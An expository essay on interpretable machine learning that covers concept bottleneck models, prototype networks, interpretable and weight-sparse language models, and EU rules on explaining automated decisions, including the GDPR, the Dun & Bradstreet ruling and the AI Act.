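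When important concepts are missing, something has to give. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no concepts that the model invents for itself and that may mean nothing to people. They also define a completeness score:

C = (information about y in c) / (information about y in c and x together)

A score of 1 means that the named concepts contain all the information in the image about the answer. A low score means that a hospital's list of concepts is missing something. The hospital can add concepts, use the side channel and accept a partial explanation, or switch the side channel off and accept a less accurate model. This is a real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but people can measure it and reduce it by finding better concepts.

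Restricting concepts to yes-or-no values doesn't completely prevent leakage. Ten such concepts can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of picture, whatever the concepts are called. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

Researchers were still arguing about leakage in 2025 and 2026. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that a score that predicts a concept well may also contain much other information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats leakage as a shortcut that networks learn when the concepts leave out information needed for the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues against the view that developers must always eliminate it.

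Leakage can help developers notice missing concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest looking for them when ordinary scores predict the answer much better than yes-or-no concepts do. A leaking model may be acceptable to someone who only wants accurate predictions. But it is a poor choice for a doctor who means to read or correct the scores, because the scores' names would be misleading.

### Prototypes that don't look alike

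Prototype networks have a similar weakness. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, gives three reasons why people consider them inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple weighted sum, the prediction depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third depends on whether image patches with similar representations in the network also look alike to people.

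Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the image parts a prototype network matches sometimes don't look alike. In one experiment, they took photographs in which the network had correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head, and changed the colour values of some pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for anyone to notice. The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a very high similarity score, and still named the right species.

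That required deliberate tampering, which is unlikely in most clinics. Another experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is more worrying. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, a difference that can arise when images come from several sources. The trained network found strong matches in compressed test photographs of those species, but the similarity scores dropped sharply when they gave it the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression, although its display showed only heads and wings.

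Rudin writes that the X-ray network studied by Zech and colleagues had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, and that this would never have gone unnoticed in an interpretable model. A prototype network might well reveal a printed word, because the matching patch would show it, but it would be much less likely to reveal a difference in compression or scanner noise, which nobody can see in a patch.

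Hoffmann and colleagues don't reject prototype networks. They found that training them on altered images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) instead adds a separate explanation of each prototype after training. These explanations may help, but they are post-hoc, and prototype networks were meant to make post-hoc explanations unnecessary.

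### Can people use the matches?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four methods on nearly 1,000 people. Two used prototypes: the network described above and ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks for a prototype at each branch. The other two produced heatmaps. One was built into the model, and the other, GradCAM, was post-hoc. Most tests used bird photographs without species names, so that people had to rely on the explanations.

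In a study of several explanation methods, including prototype networks, people found explanations persuasive even when the model was wrong. In one test, they were convinced by 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions. In another, they saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. In one case, they picked correctly only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They still preferred a model with explanations, and said they would choose one without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

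For the prototype methods, Kim and colleagues also asked people how similar the matching patches looked. People's judgements differed from the model's scores even for ordinary, unaltered photographs, which supports Hoffmann and colleagues' concern.

A model's calculation can be open to inspection at its last stage and still be too long for most people to follow. In preparing the study, the researchers removed most of the technical detail from the prototype network's explanations, which in full contain ten prototypes, the pictures they came from, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. ProtoTree had 511 decision points, which participants in a pilot found overwhelming, so the final version asked people to make only the last two decisions.

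The participants weren't bird experts, and an ornithologist might notice a bad match. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects to how the study posed its questions about prototype networks. Radiologists might still benefit from prototypes of tumours, but the results show that developers can't assume a benefit just because the design resembles the way experts talk.

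### Who supplies the concepts?

Concept bottlenecks also need attribute labels, which prototype networks do not. For the bird dataset, crowdworkers labeled 11,788 photographs for 312 attributes each, or about 3.7 million yes-or-no answers. They often disagreed about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. To handle this, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and dropped rare attributes, which left 112.

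The knee data originally had 18 findings besides the grade. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of them, including cysts, because there were too few examples to learn from and including them made the grades less accurate. A radiologist can therefore correct the findings that remain in the bottleneck, but she has nowhere to enter a cyst.

Labeling the findings in each image can reduce the number of images needed for training. On knee X-rays, the sequential model matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the data, roughly 5,300 training X-rays instead of 21,340. The extra labeling is worthwhile if a doctor is already looking at each X-ray and can note a few findings with little added effort.

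Developers can use language models to avoid most of the labelling. A developer can ask one to list the features that distinguish a sparrow from a wren, then use a network trained on captioned pictures to score how well each phrase fits a photograph. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) uses a language model's knowledge to guide the search for concepts. This makes bottlenecks practical for tasks where nobody has drawn up a list of concepts, but it also removes the labels needed to check the scores. Koh and colleagues point out that corrections make sense only if the scores match the true concepts, and they check this against labels on held-out images. Without any labels, nobody knows whether the score for "striped wing" measures stripes, so developers would still need people to label at least a sample.

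Developers can also add a bottleneck to an already trained network. They keep most of the network, compute concept scores from its internal activity and train a new final step that uses only those scores. They can add concept whitening to a trained network too, with one more pass through the training data.

These methods add concepts after training, which blurs the distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. The classification depends on how the finished system makes its predictions. If it uses the concept scores to compute every prediction, it is a new model whose accuracy must be tested again. But if the original network still makes the predictions and the concepts only describe it, they are a post-hoc explanation and, like any other, can be unfaithful to the network.

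A hospital can check a supplier's claim without settling the terminology. It can have radiologists label the concepts in a few hundred of its own scans, replace the model's concept scores with those labels, and see whether the diagnoses improve. If they get worse, the scores contained information other than the concepts they were named after.

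## Does the argument apply to large language models?

Rudin's argument still applies to many decisions that people might hand to a large language model, which is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict tokens (words or pieces of words). But the argument doesn't provide a replacement for the language model itself, because nobody has built a model that is small enough to read and can also summarise a case file or hold a conversation.

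### Where the case for simple models is weakest

Rudin's theory is that accurate simple models are likely to exist where outcomes are noisy, which implies that they will be harder to find for language. Rudin wrote in 2025 that the effect may not exist "to the same extent" where outcomes aren't noisy, and counts language among those problems. Rudin accepts that "unimaginably complex" neural networks dominate on such problems.

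Language isn't free of noise, though. A letter either mentions a previous conviction or it doesn't, but many words could come next in a sentence. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the errors of conventional language models of increasing size, with and without interpretable parts. The fits imply that even a model of unlimited size would be as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among three to six equally likely ones. Complex models probably dominate because language contains so many patterns to learn, not only because it has little noise.

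The noise in a prediction problem depends on the question, not the kind of model. Whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years is just as uncertain when a language model reads the police report as when a rule list uses three columns of data. The language model might do better because the report contains facts that no column records. But once somebody has extracted those facts, the argument for a simple model again applies to the prediction.

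In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) objects that Rudin was writing when people could still choose between an interpretable model and a black box. "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree," Leonelli writes. This is true when the task is reading a police report, but much less obviously true when the task is predicting an arrest.

### Concept bottlenecks for text

Some researchers try to make the language model itself more interpretable. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes models whose output depends on scores for named concepts. To classify texts, the researchers asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and used another program to score how well each training text matched each concept. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict those scores,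 and used a weighted sum of its predictions to choose the class.

| Texts | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with corrected scores | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News stories | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction closes almost the whole gap, but it makes the concept scores less faithful to the text. During training, it sets a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the text. If a customer praises the lobster but gives a negative review because of the price, the model is trained to score the review as if it didn't mention amazing flavours. The scores therefore reflect the text's class as well as its concepts, which is a form of leakage. The uncorrected models may better show how much using faithful concept scores reduces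 accuracy, although some of their errors could come from poor scoring.

Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything a sentence might need. Sun and colleagues therefore added a layer of unnamed features alongside the concepts, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. To keep the concepts out of the unnamed layer, they trained a classifier to detect them there, while training the layer to make the classifier fail. With this separation, turning one concept up and the others off made the model write on the intended subject 76% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 21% to 69% without it.

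But the readable part of this model had only four concepts for news: world, sport, business and technology. From these, a reader can tell that the model is writing about sport, but not why it named a particular team as the winner. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that bottlenecks often reduce accuracy by discarding information that the chosen concepts don't cover. This model's unnamed layer keeps that information in a form people can't read.

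### A model with 33,732 named concepts

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models. Their project's supervisor, Julius Adebayo, also led the tests of saliency maps described earlier. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, rather than writing one token at a time. Just before the output, it splits its internal state into three parts:

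state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The last step is linear, so a token's score is the sum of separate contributions from each part. For example, if the score for "refused" in a loan letter is 3.9, the concept "credit risk" might contribute 2.1, "formal tone" 0.6, unnamed concepts 0.8 and the remainder 0.4. Deleting the "credit risk" term at this step would lower the score to 1.8.

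The model offers three kinds of attribution:

- Input attribution estimates how much each token in the prompt affected the output.
- Concept attribution lists the contributions of the concepts, as in the example.
- Training-data attribution retrieves training passages that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that those passages caused it.

Madsen and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods may give correct attributions, but argue that nothing in ordinary training ensures it. One way to measure a word's importance, for example, is to replace it with a blank and see how the output changes. Ordinary models aren't trained on such blanks, so the change may only show how the model handles unfamiliar input. Steerling is trained on them throughout. Similarly, a program may detect a concept in an ordinary model's internal state even though the model never uses it, whereas Steerling's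 concepts are part of its calculation.

Their own input attribution falls short of this standard. They define a token's importance as the change in the output when a mask replaces the token, but they calculate it with Integrated Gradients, one of the methods covered by the impossibility theorem above. Integrated Gradients follows a path of blends between the mask and the real token, and the model was trained on masks and tokens but not on blends. Rerunning the model with one token masked at a time would match their definition better.

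The concept attributions add up exactly, but only because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the sum would be useless if the remainder dominated, and they train the model to rely less on the remainder. In the final version, concepts account for about 89% of the contributions by size. That figure includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so it doesn't show how much of the output people can understand.

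The concept names are reasonably good. In a small study, people saw only the words most associated with a concept, and in 55% of responses they said the words formed a recognisable idea. They rated names written by a language model slightly higher than names written by other people. But even a perfect name explains only the last step. The user can see that "credit risk" favoured the word "refused", but not how billions of other parameters determined that "credit risk" was relevant. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the entire model understandable.

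### What the concepts cost

These are average benchmark scores for Steerling and other models of similar size, before and after training to follow instructions:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers' average. That is roughly right for the first column of the table, but in the second column, which is closer to how people use these models, Steerling is 26% below the average of the other five. The peers used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the concepts.

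A better test is to train models with and without concepts on the same data. Madsen and colleagues did this for small models, varying the amount of compute a thousandfold, and found that concepts reduced performance only slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale. The concept parts make up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling, which helps explain the result. But there was no 8-billion-parameter version without concepts for comparison, and much larger models remain untested.

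### Circuits small enough to draw

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the inner workings of a language model understandable. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the connections, or weights, to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task.

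One task was to close a quotation with the matching quotation mark. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. One part detects the opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

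Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuits were faithful by switching off parts of the model, fixing each at its average value. The model could still do the task when they switched off everything outside a circuit, but it did much worse when they switched off only the circuit.

Reading a circuit also helped the researchers predict errors. Another model had to detect whether a list in the code was inside another list, which determines how many closing brackets are needed. Its circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a cut-off between those values separates them. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is below the cut-off. The researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

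Weight-sparse models are much closer to Rudin's ideal than concept bottlenecks are, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and a researcher needed about a day to understand each of three circuits. Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser made it more interpretable but less capable, while making it larger improved both. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

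### Looking inside ordinary models

The alternative for the most capable models is to study them after training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of these features seem to match recognisable ideas, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But Madsen and colleagues cite research in which autoencoders with different random starting points found different features, and random versions did as well as trained ones on some standard tests. Guide Labs has an interest in these criticisms because it sells an alternative, but they are serious, since a feature can have a convincing name without being a unit that the model uses.

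Circuit analysis is meant to show how features combine to produce an output. According to Gao and colleagues, one earlier method needed circuits with thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections. Another worked on models in commercial use, but couldn't fully explain what determines which earlier tokens the models draw on. Such circuits may also partly reflect the researchers' choice of features.

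Experiments can provide evidence that an explanation is faithful. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one and found the part of the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark. They then made a change in the ordinary model that corresponded to altering that part, and the ordinary model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and they concern a four-layer model choosing punctuation.

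### When the model writes out its reasons

A language model can also write out its reasoning, and this is the explanation that most users see. Madsen and colleagues cite several studies to support the claim that this text need not match the calculation behind the answer. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and writes that the applicant's income is too low. If changing only her postcode reverses the recommendation, the explanation left out a factor that affected it.

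Unlike a SHAP chart, reasoning that a large language model writes before its answer can affect that answer, because the text becomes part of the model's input. Researchers can test whether it does by changing a step and seeing if the answer changes. Even if it does, the text may omit other influences on the answer. Reasoning written after the answer can't have affected it.

### Using a language model to build a simpler one

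Language models can suggest concepts for image classifiers, and they can also help people build other interpretable models. A developer could ask one to suggest features for a point score, then test those features on past cases. If staff can enter the values of those features themselves, the finished score doesn't need a language model, and anyone can check its calculation.

When the evidence is text, the language model may have to read every case. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier method in which GPT-4 labels the concepts in a text and a weighted sum makes the decision. Labelling is slow, since 560,000 encyclopedia entries with 476 concepts each would need about 267 million queries. They tested a smaller version in which Llama 3 labelled 1,000 texts per dataset. This version was 92.7% accurate on film reviews and 89.7% on news, about two and five percentage points below the ordinary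 network.

Leonelli proposes a similar division of labour for decisions such as benefit claims. A language model would read the documents and fill in facts such as employment status, income and residency. A Bayesian network, which maps how facts depend on one another and assigns a probability to each link, would then calculate the result. If the facts were inconsistent, the network would send a question back to the language model. Experts would set up the network in advance, so a claimant could challenge a particular fact or link. Leonelli calls translating text into facts the most uncertain part of the design, and supports the proposal with a hypothetical benefit claim rather than an experiment.

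This resembles 2HELPS2B, the seizure score, where trained reviewers read the brain waves and a six-line score calculates the risk. When a language model does the reading, that step remains a black box, but people can check each fact against the documents. If the model got each of six facts right 98% of the time, with independent errors, about 11% of claims would contain a mistake. A claimant could find an incorrect income by looking at her payslip, but she could not check the facts behind a decision if the language model returned only "refused".

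### High-stakes use without a comparison

Leonelli writes that language models already make or inform decisions in public administration, healthcare and law. But she cites a 2021 paper by Bommasani and colleagues, which can't show how agencies used the models in 2025 or 2026. The experiments above don't show this either, since they used reviews, news, encyclopedia entries, Python code and general benchmarks. None of them compared a language model with a point score or rule list for decisions about bail, benefits or treatment.

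An agency could compare two systems on closed cases whose outcomes it knows. In the first, a language model would read each file and decide directly. In the second, the same model would use the file to fill in a form, and the decision would be based on a point score calculated from the form. If the two were equally accurate, the agency would have little reason to let the language model decide. If the first were more accurate, staff could look at the cases where the two disagreed and check whether the form was missing a relevant fact or the language model was using information it shouldn't.

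## What do laws and regulators require?

Companies that profit from a black box have little reason to compare it with an interpretable model unless the law requires it. Rudin proposes two laws that would. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker law would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are. The main European laws contain neither rule. They give people a right to an explanation of some decisions, and some kinds of post-hoc explanation would probably satisfy it.

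### Proving that two models are equally accurate

Rudin's proposed ban would hold companies accountable for selling a black box when an equally accurate transparent model exists, perhaps by treating the sale as false advertising. Taken literally, it would require companies to prove that no transparent model can do the task before they produce a black box. Exact search programs can prove that no seven-leaf tree does better on the training data, but no program can rule out every kind of model that somebody might call transparent. A workable ban would probably require companies to try an agreed list of methods, or let outsiders get a black box disallowed by building a transparent model that matches it. Outsiders would need the company's data to do that, but loan and medical records are confidential.

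Whether two models are "equally accurate" is also hard to judge. Suppose a lender tests a black box and an interpretable model on 1,000 past loans. The models disagree on 100 loans, and the black box is right on 55 of those and the interpretable model on 45. The black box is one percentage point more accurate on this test, but if the models were equally accurate overall, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. With these results, a lender required to prove that its black box is more accurate would fail, and so would a regulator required to prove that the two models are equally accurate.

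With 100,000 loans and the same rates, chance could no longer explain the one-point gap between the models, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether that gap justifies a black box. A ban that applied only to exact ties would rarely apply, because one model nearly always performs slightly better. In the TabArena benchmark, the median gap in AUC between an explainable boosting machine and a strong neural network was only 0.002. The ban therefore needs a margin, and a margin that is reasonable for a bank with a million applications may be wrong for a court.

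The reporting rule doesn't need a margin, because anyone can judge from the two figures whether the extra accuracy is worth having. It also forces companies to try interpretable methods. But a company that wants to sell its black box could put little effort into the interpretable model. Rudin describes the same problem in research, where journals and conferences often reject papers with small gains, which encourages researchers to tune competing methods badly. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to make companies more careful. That would work only if outsiders could repeat the comparison, or if a regulator tested both models on records the company had never seen.

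Rudin thinks the ban could at least stop companies from selling models that predict reoffending, and possibly credit-scoring models, but accepts that applying it too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under Article 15, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Rudin complained in 2019 that it wasn't clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

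The Court of Justice answered much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had already sent CK a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the score CK received suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that led the operator to refuse her.

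The Viennese court's expert thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

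The words "actually applied" count against surrogate models. In an earlier example, a surrogate matched every output of a black box but gave a man's prior offences as the reason, although the black box had used his district. A company that gave him that reason would be describing a procedure it hadn't applied. A statement about what would have changed the result is safer, because the company can check it by running the model. The judgment doesn't discuss SHAP or LIME, but a SHAP chart might not be enough on its own, because it may not tell the applicant whether a higher income would help.

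An interpretable model doesn't guarantee compliance either. A lender that sent an applicant 40 unlabelled curves would fail the court's clarity test, but one that sent a six-line point score might pass with little further explanation.

The ruling also requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides in each case how much the person may see. The authority or court can then check whether the explanation matches the model, which CK could not do alone. The ruling held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. In Eric Loomis's case, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let the weights behind COMPAS stay secret and only required presentence reports to warn judges of that.

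An earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA makes it harder for companies to avoid the GDPR right by simply having an employee sign off on each score. As the law firm Arthur Cox notes, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The rules may change, because a package of amendments to the GDPR was awaiting final approval in July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues.

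### Explaining a decision without revealing the model

By accepting that it may be enough to say what would have changed the result, the Court of Justice came close to a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. They presented counterfactual explanations as a way to give people something useful while the company keeps its model secret. Suppose a lender secretly uses this formula, with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 60:

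score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

An applicant who earns £36,000 and owes £6,000 scores 72 − 18 = 54. The lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned £3,000 more, or if she had owed £2,000 less. She can act on either statement without seeing the formula. If she hears both, she can work out that £2,000 of debt counts as much as £3,000 of income, so a few counterfactuals could reveal a formula this short, though they would reveal very little of a large neural network.

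Rudin objects that the most useful counterfactual is the one the applicant can achieve most easily, and the lender doesn't know which one that is. In Rudin's example, an applicant could qualify either by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by 50%, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Which is easier depends on the applicant, so the lender would have to ask each one how hard every change would be, and her answer might prove wrong once she tried to earn more.

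If the lender published its formula, the applicant could work out the easiest change that would get her approved. A lender using a black box could offer some of the same benefit by letting applicants enter different incomes and debts and see the decision. That would answer Rudin's objection about how hard different changes are fairly well, at least for changes the applicant thinks of trying. It would not tell her whether the rule is fair or leaves out something important about her circumstances.

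### When the explainer wants to win

The lender can also choose which counterfactual to give. Suppose another applicant would score exactly 60, but the model takes off six points because of her district. The lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with £2,000 less debt. It could just as truthfully say that she would have got it if she lived elsewhere, but that explanation could lead to a discrimination claim.

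Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for most of the legal purposes people have in mind, because the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. They call these situations adversarial and distinguish them from cooperative ones, where everyone wants the system to work well. Developers looking for faults are cooperating, and so, largely, are a company and the doctors who use its skin cancer detector. A bank and a customer it has turned down are adversaries. The bank expects the customer to use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to give one that makes the decision hard to contest.

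A bank can give a self-serving explanation without lying, because different methods, and different settings of one method, can explain the same decision differently. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can pick the explanation that suits it without anyone noticing. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment with bail records shows that an explanation can even hide a model's use of race and gender. Their rules left out both but nearly always agreed with a classifier that used them.

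Bordt and colleagues argue that checking the explanations doesn't solve the problem, because an examiner can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the decisions directly. In the example above, she could change only the district on thousands of applications and count how many decisions change, without needing the bank's explanation.

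They conclude that anyone who wants to give the company no discretion has to require an interpretable or otherwise constrained model instead of a black box. Whether a black box is acceptable in other cases depends on how well outsiders can audit it, which they regard as an open research question. Interpretable models still leave some discretion, because a bank can choose among many equally accurate ones. But once the bank has chosen, anyone who sees the model can see the deduction for the district.

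The evidence in earlier sections fits this argument. Heatmaps helped most in a factory, where workers and their employer both wanted to find defects. Oh's defence of explanations concerned scientists, who have no reason to mislead themselves about how diabetes works. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling reduces the conflict somewhat by letting an authority or court see what the company wants to hide. But the company still writes the explanation, and an applicant who believes it may never complain.

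### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, as well as AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 13 deals with transparency, but its drafts left room for different readings of that word. The 2021 draft required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable users to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". "Users" here means the organisations that run the system, not the people it is used to assess. Bordt and colleagues concluded that the draft didn't require an explanation in the computer science sense, and that it left open what "interpret" meant technically. A hospital could plausibly have met the requirement with a black box, good documentation and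 a post-hoc explanation tool. A requirement that people be able to trace exactly how the system processes its input would have excluded black boxes.

In June 2023, proposed amendments would have gone further by requiring developers to use "all technical means available", in line with the state of the art, to make the output interpretable. That comes closer to Rudin's ban, since an accurate interpretable model is one such means. But Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, argue that policymakers generally don't ask whether an explanation is built into a model or added afterwards, and that they should, especially for high-risk uses. They run a company with its own technique for explainable models, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

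Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone subject to a decision based on the output of an Annex III system can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR, the article doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply when a loan officer reads a score and then decides.

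A post-hoc explanation would probably satisfy Article 86, but a bank could arguably comply without one, by telling the applicant that the model put her risk of default above the bank's limit and that the loan officer saw no reason to overrule it. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of consumer organisations BEUC, argues that Article 86 should require much more. BEUC thinks the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling should guide how the article is read, and that people should learn what data the system used and how it reached the outcome. It wants official guidelines to say so. It also notes that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide the explanation.

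In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. These are the dates now in force:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 13 for Annex III systems, such as credit assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 13 for AI in regulated products |
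| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027, even though the postponement doesn't mention it. The provisions that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A private lender that starts using a black box in 2027 could therefore keep it for years without having to meet the new requirements. Even copies sold later are exempt if the design stays the same.

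For regulated products, the European Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements, including those on transparency, where other EU product law protects people equally well. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

### The cost of requiring interpretable models

North American proposals have also relied on explanations. The White House's non-binding 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* called for "notice and explanation" of automated decisions. The US standards agency NIST published four non-binding principles, including that explanations should be accurate. A 2022 Canadian bill would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction".

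Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* that post-hoc methods can't deliver what such laws promise, because the explanations are not unique, not sincere and produced only after the fact. An applicant who could receive several different explanations of one refusal doesn't know which to act on. If the explanation doesn't contain the actual reasons, she can't use it to have the decision reviewed. She also can't tell whether anyone deserves blame, because blame depends on why a decision was made. Babic and Cohen call these methods "insincere-by-design" and consider them of little value to legislators who want transparency.

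The first objection is weaker than the others. An applicant who could either earn £3,000 more or owe £2,000 less has two explanations, and both show the applicant what to do. Having several explanations becomes a problem when the lender picks one to hide another, or when following the advice doesn't change the lender's decision.

Babic and Cohen agree with Rudin that interpretable models can provide much of what people want from explanations. But they think a law requiring such models would give some patients worse predictions, because in some cases, in medicine and elsewhere, the most accurate algorithm can't be interpretable. They want legislators to face that choice openly instead of using post-hoc explanations to hide it.

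How much accuracy would be lost depends on which models the law accepts. Babic and Cohen mainly have in mind simple models such as linear regressions and shallow decision trees, a narrower group than Rudin's. On the data about customers leaving a telephone company, a law that accepted only models as simple as logistic regression would lose a lot of accuracy, but one that also accepted explainable boosting machines would lose almost none. However, the broader law would let a bank use a model with thousands of table entries, which a rejected applicant could read only with charts and probably some help.
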